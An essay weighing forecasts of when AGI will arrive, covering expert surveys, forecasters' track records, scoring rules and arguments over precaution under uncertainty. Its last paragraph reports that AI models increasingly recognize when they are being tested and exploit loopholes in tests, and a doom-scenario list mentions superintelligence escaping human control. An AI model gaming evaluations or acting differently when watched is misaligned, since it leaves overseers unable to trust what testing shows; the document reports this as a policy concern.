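Published forecasts show that many well-informed people think strong AI within ten or fifteen years is a serious possibility, but they can't show whether the probability is nearer 10% or 40%. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI correctly, because it hasn't arrived. The best substitute is forecasters' record on related questions. Most of the famous failed forecasts overestimated AI, while most forecasts of AI test scores in the past few years have been too low.

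### Who is forecasting, and what

One of the most detailed surveys is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. It questions 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work on AI policy. It also questions about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

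AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published AI research. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, combines the entries into one. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's small team, builds its own models of AI progress. The table compares their median dates with LEAP's, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Sarma and colleagues report the dates for AI Impacts and Metaculus.

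| Source | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
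| Metaculus, early 2026 | A system that meets the site's own criteria, which are easier than many definitions of AGI | About 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |

LEAP's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The median date under that assumption is 2050, so these experts give AGI by 2050 roughly a 40% chance overall (half of 80%). Similarly, the 25% chance they give to AGI by 2039 becomes about 20%, and the 75% chance by 2065 becomes about 60%. If the probability rises evenly from 2050 to 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

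The same people can give very different answers when the definition changes. In 2022 the institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, meaning a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much as that would. They gave a 3.8% chance that by 2070 world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak within a year.

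LEAP shows something similar. On average, its experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. That is well above their median forecast of about 20% for AGI by 2039. Perhaps they think AI could transform the world without doing every job. Part of the gap may also come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high answers can pull up an average.

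Definitions don't explain Kokotajlo's early date, though, because his target is one of the most demanding in the table.

Some of the answers are also inconsistent. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky points out that researchers in a 2017 survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061, but didn't expect them to automate AI research, which is one of those tasks, until about 2104. He concludes that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the 15% jump in output a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070, but only a 3% chance of happening by 2100.

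Even a careful survey's results can be misreported. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute that runs LEAP first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the panelists had not given probabilities. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow might reasonably guess that 0% of her neighbours will say it rained, because it will probably stay dry. The institute has since corrected its wording.

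### Forecasts that came too early

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. One explanation is that a date in that range makes the predictor's work sound important but probably can't be proved wrong until after the predictor retires.

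They also tested a theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In the published figures, 34% of expert predictions and 39% of the others put AI 16 to 25 years away. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore can't show that experts do no better than other people, although Sarma and colleagues quoted the finding again in 2026. The predicted dates still vary widely, which is a good reason not to trust any one of them.

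The forecast date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier, from about 2061 in the 2017 report to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The forecast wait shrank from more than 40 years to 24, so these researchers have not just been repeating the same number of years, which would have moved the date later. But 24 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common among predictions, and so are the 24 and 21 years that LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave in 2026.

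A narrower forecast also came too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading scans, one part of the job.

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. After six months, he could claim 90% only for many of the teams at his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026. Amodei was roughly right about where Anthropic was heading but wrong about the date, and he was further off for programmers elsewhere.

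A list of failed AGI predictions can make forecasters look more biased than they are. As long as AGI doesn't exist, every prediction that has come due was too early. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions by 2012, when nobody could yet have shown that a prediction for 2080 was too late. To find out whether forecasters also underestimate progress, one has to check forecasts of things that have already happened.

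### Forecasts that came too late

In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The jump was smaller than it sounds, but the forecast was still far too low.

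Experts and superforecasters had made the same mistake in the institute's 2022 tournament, where they underestimated progress on three other tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

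In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which suggested that the forecast was too low.

Not every group's forecasts have been too low. Forecasters who took a survey about AI in 2025 were about right on test scores, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

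Whether LEAP's date of 2050 is also too late depends on what the tests measure. If they measure progress towards AGI, experts who keep underestimating the scores probably also expect AGI too late. If companies can raise the scores without getting much closer to AGI, an expert could be wrong about every test and still right about 2050. The previous section gave reasons to think the truth is somewhere in between. The experts have changed their minds only slightly. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, their average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

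Forecast dates for AGI have generally moved earlier too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, though no group seemed especially reliable. Metaculus's forecast moved the most, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

A forecaster who expects to lower her date next year should lower it now, so nobody should be able to predict which way she will revise a good forecast. The long run of revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggests that forecasters adjusted too slowly in the past, but it doesn't follow that today's dates are still too late. In late 2025, Kokotajlo revised his date in the other direction, from about 2027 to about 2030.

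### Can a 2% forecast be wrong?

Some skeptics object that a claim such as "there is a 2% chance of AGI within a decade" is unfalsifiable, because a decade without AGI would be consistent with a forecast of 2%, 20% or even 60%.

This objection is right about the 2% forecast but weaker against the 60% forecast. Suppose a third forecaster said 0.002%, and AGI doesn't arrive. The forecasters who said 0.002%, 2% and 60% had given that outcome probabilities of 99.998%, 98% and 40%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the 0.002% forecaster is therefore about 1.02 over the 2% forecaster (99.998 ÷ 98) and 2.5 over the 60% forecaster (99.998 ÷ 40). Anyone who had trusted all three equally should now trust the 60% forecaster noticeably less, but would have almost no reason to prefer the 0.002% forecaster to the 2% forecaster. If AGI does arrive, the likelihood ratio favours the 2% forecaster over the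 0.002% forecaster by 1,000 to 1.

A single question rarely gives strong evidence about which forecaster is better, but small differences add up over many questions. It would take about 150 independent questions on which nothing happened for the results to favor the 0.002% forecaster by 20 to 1 over someone who keeps saying 2%, and four such questions to favor him as strongly over someone who keeps saying 60%.

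The next decade will happen only once, so forecasting tournaments ask about many nearer events, such as test scores. Another LEAP question, cited by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is when self-driving cars will make up 20% of American ride-hailing trips.

Tournaments often score the answers with a penalty called the Brier score:

penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the real chance is 20%. A forecaster who says 20% has an average penalty of 0.16, one who says 50% has 0.25, and one who says 5% has about 0.18. Over many questions, forecasters do best by giving their honest probability, because exaggerating in either direction raises their average penalty.

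Scoring can separate forecasters fairly quickly when something surprising happens. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold standard at the Olympiad, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favored the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Had no AI reached gold standard, the ratio would have favored the superforecasters by only 1.07. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. So far, scoring hasn't shown which group's date for AGI deserves more trust.

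Forecasters' track records may never show very clearly how far they can be relied on for transformative AI, because the questions that can be scored are about much nearer events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, but AGI in 2047 is more than 7,000 days away. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a larger study of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often things happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Those forecasts were made anywhere from hours to years ahead.

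AI forecasters have the same limitation. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less conventional questions. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse when forecasting what would happen if another event happened first.

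Forecasts of AI progress also tend to be right or wrong together, so someone who failed to foresee one new training method can be wrong about the results of ten tests at once.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory for predicting what advanced AI will do. The third way is personal judgment, but nobody has shown that forecasters have any skill at predicting events like this.

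Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that estimates of extinction risk from AI are feelings expressed as probabilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of discussion did not resolve the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that one group's intuition is not such a reason.

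One reply is that a government that ignores the numbers and decides to do nothing is still assuming something about the risk, and that assumption is easier to challenge if someone writes it down. Another is that a number can be useful without being precise. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for while still arguing about how likely those contingencies are. These replies show why it can be worth making an estimate, but not that the estimates are accurate, so they don't support a policy that makes sense at 3% but not at 0.38%.

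Only part of the argument applies to timelines. Past cases are a weak guide to when AGI will arrive, as the attempts to work out a prior showed, but there are at least other technologies to compare it with. The objection about theory applies in full, because no theory gives a date. The objection about skill is only partly right. Nobody has shown skill at predicting AGI itself, but a forecaster who expects it in 2030 should also expect certain things in 2027 and 2028, and others can check whether they happen. Early events that would test a forecast of extinction are much harder to find.

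Estimating the chance of catastrophe also requires estimating when powerful AI will arrive, what it will do, and how well people will control it. Many questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) therefore asked panelists to assume a particular speed of AI progress. Even with a perfect timeline forecast, the rest of the estimate could still be guesswork.

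Narayanan later co-wrote the paper that introduced LEAP. This is consistent with his argument, because many of LEAP's questions will have clear answers within a few years.

### How much weight to give the experts

AGI forecasting lacks the agreement and testing that make it reasonable to trust climate scientists on global warming without checking their calculations. Nearly all climate scientists agree, and rival teams have spent decades testing each other's models. AGI forecasters may not yet agree even on what counts as evidence. They rely on a few models, mostly the work of single teams or individuals, and Sarma and colleagues found that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce them. One influential model depends on how much computation the human brain does, and estimates of that differ by orders of magnitude.

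Experts also tend to do badly at tasks like forecasting AGI. Drawing on earlier research, Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts do best when they repeat a task often and quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, whereas someone who predicts AGI may wait for decades. They add that people are fairly good at predicting when steady work will finish a project, and much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea. An expert's date for AGI deserves some trust if AGI needs only more computers and engineering, but knowing current systems well may not help much if it needs a discovery.

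Experts also choose where to work partly because of what they already believe. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who suggests that people optimistic about current methods are more likely to join companies that use them. If so, company staff would expect AGI sooner than academics do even if nobody exaggerated to please investors. Their agreement would add little evidence, because people who already held that view were more likely to join.

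Barfield also reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Skeptics can fairly cite this against a company that says it only needs bigger models. But the question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher could agree that scaling is unlikely to be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2035.

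AI companies also have the commercial interest that fergusq described, which weakens their predictions as evidence. People sometimes offer the companies' spending as separate evidence, since they would be unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something they thought impossible. Sarma and colleagues give this some weight but note that it is circular, because the companies that spend the most often also predict the earliest dates. A company might also spend heavily because it fears what would happen if a competitor built transformative AI first.

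Sarma and colleagues rate the general move towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, but have low confidence in any particular date. They stress that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved the same way. But these sources are not fully independent, because the people behind them read each other's work and react to the same new systems. ChatGPT, for example, could have shortened everyone's estimates at once.

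Someone who distrusts all these forecasts still shouldn't ignore them, because her own judgment has no better record. Mathers made this argument to fergusq. Suppose a skeptic thinks AGI by the end of 2030 has a 1% chance, but grants a 10% chance that Kokotajlo, who gives it about 50%, is the better guide. Her estimate should then be

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Most of that 5.9% comes from the one forecaster she thinks is probably wrong. By the same arithmetic, any confident stranger could raise her estimate, so she needs a reason for the 10%. Fergusq is right that fame isn't enough, but a good record on shorter-term questions would be a reason. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panelists who did best on questions like the LiveCodeBench one and see what else they expect. The panel disagreed widely about that test. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score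 of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%.

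## Does weak evidence justify low urgency?

If nobody can predict when strong AI will arrive, nobody can rule out the next few years. People who say AI is unpredictable therefore have no basis for treating it as a distant problem, though they often do. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify any particular precaution either. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on whether the chance of strong AI arriving that soon is closer to 10%, 1% or one in a billion, and on whether better evidence would come in time to be useful.

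### Cowen's case for going ahead

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, written in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the economist Tyler Cowen makes one of the best-known arguments from uncertainty. His subject is existential risk, which here means the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He starts by claiming that nobody can foresee where a radical technology will lead beyond the short term. When the printing press was new, nobody knew that it would help bring about the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

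He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific story about the future as pretty unlikely, including the ones in which everybody dies. He says those stories deserve particular wariness because destroying is easier than creating, so a disaster takes only a moment to describe, while nobody can explain in detail how a good future would work. He adds that the longer people talk about AI, the more pessimistic they become and the more they believe they can predict what will happen.

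Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, with little radical technological change and little physical danger from abroad, and he thinks it is ending whatever happens with AI. Stopping AI would have unpredictable results too. China might take the lead, and people would lose a tool that could help with other threats to humanity. He doesn't believe countries would agree to stop together.

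The strongest version of Cowen's argument compares the future with advanced AI to the future without it. He argues that nobody can predict either one, but advanced AI would at least bring the benefits of more intelligence, and a story about extinction is too speculative to outweigh them. Cowen supports research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has funded some of it, but he objects to drastic restriction. In a podcast he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he says that the people who worry about extinction need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

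Cowen applies his agnosticism unevenly. In the same essay he predicts that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation will fail. He could reasonably defend these as rough judgments based on history, but people who worry about extinction can make rough judgments too.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He couldn't tell exactly how Cowen got from uncertainty to reassurance, so he considered three possibilities and rejected them all.

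Cowen might mean that almost nothing ever threatens to kill all of humanity, so the chance stays very low until somebody produces strong evidence. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and few people would conclude that this one was harmless. Advanced AI is also new. As the earlier discussion of reference classes showed, a person can get almost any base rate for it by choosing what to compare it with.

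Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. As noted earlier, these outcomes needn't be equally likely, and Alexander points out that they also aren't equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more cases than a story in which their religion obliges them to give one civilization gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years. Inventing a hundred more harmless stories doesn't make the alien ship any less dangerous.

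Finally, Cowen might be giving zero probability to anything that nobody has proved. Alexander says doctors made this mistake in early 2020. They found no study of whether the new coronavirus could spread from person to person, announced that there was "no evidence" that it could, and opposed quarantines. They had no evidence that it *couldn't*, either, but they treated that as the default. They had good reason to take the possibility seriously before anybody finished a study, because SARS, a related virus, had spread between people in 2003.

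Alexander argues that a low estimate for an unproved claim needs a reason, and that a lack of studies isn't one. He doesn't give such claims even odds by default. If nobody has tested whether some drug cures cancer, he assumes that it doesn't, because most drugs don't. He puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 33%, so he expects humanity to survive. Cowen calls the possibility "distant", and Alexander complains that this could mean 1%, 10% or 33%.

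Alexander's reply is less fair to Cowen than it looks. Its quotations leave out Cowen's support for alignment research and the passage about the plane, so a reader would not learn that Cowen was comparing AI with the alternatives. "Therefore, it'll be fine" is a poor summary of that argument. Alexander is still right about one step in it. Cowen's argument works only if the chance of extinction is small enough to ignore when choosing between the two futures, and our inability to predict the future can't establish that.

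### From extinction to dates

Cowen and Alexander are arguing about whether AI will kill everyone, not about when it will become powerful. Cowen's views don't support a skeptic who thinks AGI is many decades away. He called AI a "truly major, transformational" advance in 2023, and Cowen and Balwit (2025), in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, expect AI to unsettle people's idea of what a person is.

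Alexander's criticism of the fallacy does apply to dates. He says people committed it about timelines for years, reasoning that because nobody knew when AGI would come, it must be far off. If someone is waiting for a bus without a timetable, not knowing when it will come is a bad reason to assume there is time to buy a coffee, and just as bad a reason to expect the bus within a minute. Real ignorance should lower a 90% forecast of AGI by 2030 as well as raise a 0.1% one.

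Bouchard came close to the fallacy in his exchange with Byrnes. He cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that predicting the content of a new scientific discovery amounts to making the discovery. Bouchard concluded that trying to guess such probabilities is nearly pointless. If so, it is also nearly pointless to claim that a new approach to AI is "extremely unlikely" to produce AGI within seven years. Deutsch's argument supports having no forecast, and Bouchard had a very confident one. (He also had evidence about the weaknesses of language models, which doesn't depend on Deutsch.)

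Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely applies to dates too, but it is less reassuring than it seems because small yearly chances accumulate. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, is 3%. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then about 26%.

The starship analogy is less useful here because in it, astronomers have already seen the ship coming. A skeptic about timelines doubts that there is a ship, or thinks it is several light years away. Answering her requires evidence about the distance, such as the priors and test results discussed earlier.

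### Does arguing make people overconfident?

Alexander quotes Cowen's claim that argument creates an illusion of predictability, but he doesn't really answer it. He discusses how a person might move from uncertainty to a low probability, while Cowen is also describing how people arrive at high ones. If nearly everyone who discusses the far future for long enough becomes a pessimist, they would do so whether or not AI was dangerous, so their pessimism would be very little evidence of danger (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

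*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint that most stories of doom depend on a series of assumptions, for example that superintelligence is possible, that it escapes human control and that it decides to destroy humanity. A story with five steps has a 33% chance if each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, but only a 3% chance if each has a 50% chance. Someone who has spent years defending the steps may no longer be able to tell 80% from 50%. Multiplying the steps can also understate the risk, because a disaster might happen in a way that skips some of them.

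Cowen's point is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of doom, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Someone who ignores all the arguments goes back to what she believed before hearing them, and Alexander is right that there is no agreed base rate to go back to. She would also have to ignore the hopeful arguments, including Cowen's.

People can talk themselves into believing that AGI is far away, too. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was a very long way off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said a robot would not be able to put away dishes from a dishwasher without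 breaking them. The other said AI would not reach 80% or 90% on the Winograd schemas, a language test on which the best result was then 50% or 60%. A few months later, somebody reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the panel's predictions had not failed. But it is odd to be surer about what AI can't do in several decades than about what it can't do in two years. His question is a useful check on any confident timeline, long or short. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should be able to name the least impressive thing that AI must do by 2028.

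### The argument from a 1% chance

Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* needs much less confidence than any of these forecasts. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing makes it impossible in principle, and nobody should assume that society will prevent it.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. Reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
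3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it.
4. People should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of humanity losing control of its future, and a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.

Chappell concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. His 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within five years and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, the chance of catastrophe from an arrival in those years is 0.1%. Chappell could reply that a 0.1% chance of ending humanity is still high, but some readers will probably mistake the 1% for the chance of catastrophe.

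As an earlier section described, Fergusq disputed the 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade. Effective altruists commonly choose causes by asking how important, neglected, and tractable a problem is (tractability is how much good extra work would do). Fergusq thinks AI risk fails all three tests, and would still not be neglected or tractable if the 1% were right.

On whether the risk is neglected, fergusq pointed out that AI companies, many other organizations and some governments already take it very seriously, and that AI safety research receives massive funding. This is partly true. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most of these efforts are voluntary, though, and a company can publish a plan without having safeguards that work.

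This objection also answers a slightly different question from Chappell's. A donor choosing where to send her next $1,000 should care how much money a problem already gets, but Chappell's question is whether society should take precautions against a risk. The fact that some people are already taking precautions doesn't show that the risk doesn't deserve them. If governments and companies are already spending enough, they have accepted Chappell's conclusion.

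The objection about tractability is harder to answer. Fergusq argues that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, so most current research is on side issues that have no measurable effect on the risk. For the same reason, governments don't know what kind of system to regulate, so they could only ban AI research in general, which would do a lot of harm. The ban would also prevent the safety research needed to lift it.

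Chappell didn't try to answer this, saying he knew too little about safety research. Mathers tentatively suggested that anyone who admits a small chance that current AI is relevant to superintelligence should also admit some chance that current safety work is relevant. That seems right, but it would justify only a modest hope that the work will help.

Byrnes's own research is a better reply. He doubts that language models will become AGI, so he studies other designs. In 2022 Yann LeCun published a plan for a different kind of AI, and Byrnes responded with a detailed argument that the design had an unsolved alignment problem. Nobody had built the system, but LeCun had described it well enough for someone to look for faults, so such research is possible. It may not prove useful, because LeCun's design may never work, and he had not publicly responded to the criticism.

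Some preparations don't require knowing how the technology will work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres across several democratic countries and helping officials understand the likely problems in advance. It argues for starting early because AI may speed up research much more than it speeds up institutions. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce meetings of its expert advisers at least 15 days ahead. That may be part of the reason its meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. An agency can shorten that kind of delay only by changing its rules before an emergency.

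So fergusq's objection is strongest against technical work on systems that nobody has described, and much weaker against improving institutions. But someone still has to show that a particular institutional measure would help, and Chappell's 1% is not evidence that it would.

### Pascal's wager and its reverse

Arguments for taking precautions against an unlikely disaster remind some people of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think He probably doesn't exist. He reasoned that believers lose little if they are wrong and gain an infinite reward if they are right, and that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The standard objection is that the same reasoning supports every religion that promises an infinite reward, including religions that punish each other's followers.

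Philosophers have a version without infinity, called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a man for his wallet, which contains $100, and promises to bring him $1 quadrillion tomorrow. The man thinks there is only one chance in a trillion that the stranger is telling the truth. But the expected value is

1/1,000,000,000,000 × $1,000,000,000,000,000 = $1,000

which is ten times what he would give up. If he decides that the chance is really a thousand times lower, the stranger can make the promise a thousand times bigger. Almost everyone agrees that the man should keep his wallet, although philosophers disagree about exactly where the calculation goes wrong.

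Critics think that people who worry about AI are being mugged in this way. Bouchard asked Mathers whether he should also give Hinduism at least a 1% chance of being true. Hinduism has 1.2 billion followers, including far more scientists and philosophers than believe in near-term AGI, and the stakes would be very large if it were true.

Byrnes accepts that Pascal's wager is a bad argument, but he accuses skeptics of making a worse one, an "insane bizarro-world reversal" of it. In the wager, people prepare for something because there is a slight chance that it will happen, whereas these skeptics refuse to prepare because there is a slight chance that it won't. This is like putting a heater next to the curtains because nobody can guarantee that it will burn the house down. Byrnes would consider acting on a 10% or 1% chance, and sometimes on less. He points out that it makes sense to work on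 keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists, even though nobody can be certain that any terrorist is trying to get one.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof before preparing, but Bouchard didn't ask for certainty. He put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1% and objected to people planning their entire lives around that possibility. Byrnes said he doesn't do that, and that his own best guess is somewhat later than 2032.

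### Is 1% a small number?

A 1% chance is far larger than the mugger's one in a trillion. A typical house has well under a 1% chance of burning down in any given year, yet homeowners buy insurance, and people consider that sensible. They would still buy it if the house were worth half as much, whereas the mugging works only because the mugger can promise as much as he likes.

People can also learn to recognize a 1% chance. A forecaster who gives 1% to several hundred events can check whether about one in a hundred happens. Nobody can check an estimate of one in a trillion that way, and at that level the opposite outcome may be just as likely. For example, the stranger might punish the man *because* he gave up his wallet. Acting on a 10% estimate is even easier to defend, since most people would take precautions against a 10% chance of losing something they cared about.

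An argument for preparing can still become a Pascal's mugging if the stakes it counts are large enough. Some people multiply the chance of extinction by the trillions of people who might otherwise live in the future. Even a one in a billion chance would then seem to justify an enormous effort, and the estimate of the chance would hardly matter. Chappell's argument doesn't need to count future people, because the deaths of the people now alive would be bad enough.

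Even if the risk itself is 1%, one person working to reduce it can still be acting on a tiny probability. A researcher's work might have one chance in ten million of changing the outcome. That might be a reason for her to choose a different career, but it isn't a reason for a government, which can fund thousands of researchers, to ignore the risk.

All of this assumes that the 1% has some support. If Chappell had picked a number only because it sounds too modest to argue with, the same argument would work for any imaginable disaster. Mathers admitted that people could demand action on any technology by saying it might arrive soon. He would take the claim seriously only when capable organizations are trying to build the technology and leading scientists think they might succeed, as is true of AGI. Hinduism makes a different kind of claim, so the number of its followers doesn't help to estimate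 when anyone will build a technology.

Davidson's simplest calculation gives some support to Chappell's figure. It puts the chance of AGI arriving in the five years after 2025 at about 1.3%, without counting evidence from current systems. The prior for superintelligence should be lower, but that evidence pushes the estimate back up. Chappell's 1% seems reasonable as a rough judgment, though someone could also defend 0.3%.

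If a critic showed that the 1% had no support, the chance would return to the prior, which fergusq puts at about 0.1% for a decade, rather than fall to zero. Cheap precautions might still be worthwhile at that level, though Chappell could no longer call the risk "credible" by his own standard. If the critic showed that the chance was one in a billion, the argument would fail unless it relied on Pascal's kind of reasoning.

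### The evidence dilemma

Someone who accepts that the chance is worth worrying about might still prefer to wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

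More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisory panel. Sayash Kapoor was one of the report's writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu were senior advisers, so concern about the dilemma isn't limited to people who expect AGI soon. The contributors don't recommend any particular policy.

The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), argued more strongly against waiting. If AI abilities jumped suddenly, waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk. It also described ways to make the choice between acting now and waiting less stark. Some companies and governments are setting up early-warning systems that trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Others ask developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release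 instead of the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a middle position. The researchers grant that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but for severe harms they still reject watching first and responding afterwards. They start work on some risks now and defer others until they know more about the abilities involved, because some worries may prove unfounded. They expect to foresee the deferred risks as long as safety research speeds up along with AI. That is a large assumption, and DeepMind has a commercial reason to find it plausible.

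Waiting makes the most sense when better evidence is likely to arrive soon, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until people are using the model. A government that waits for conclusive test results could wait a long time and then get the wrong answer.

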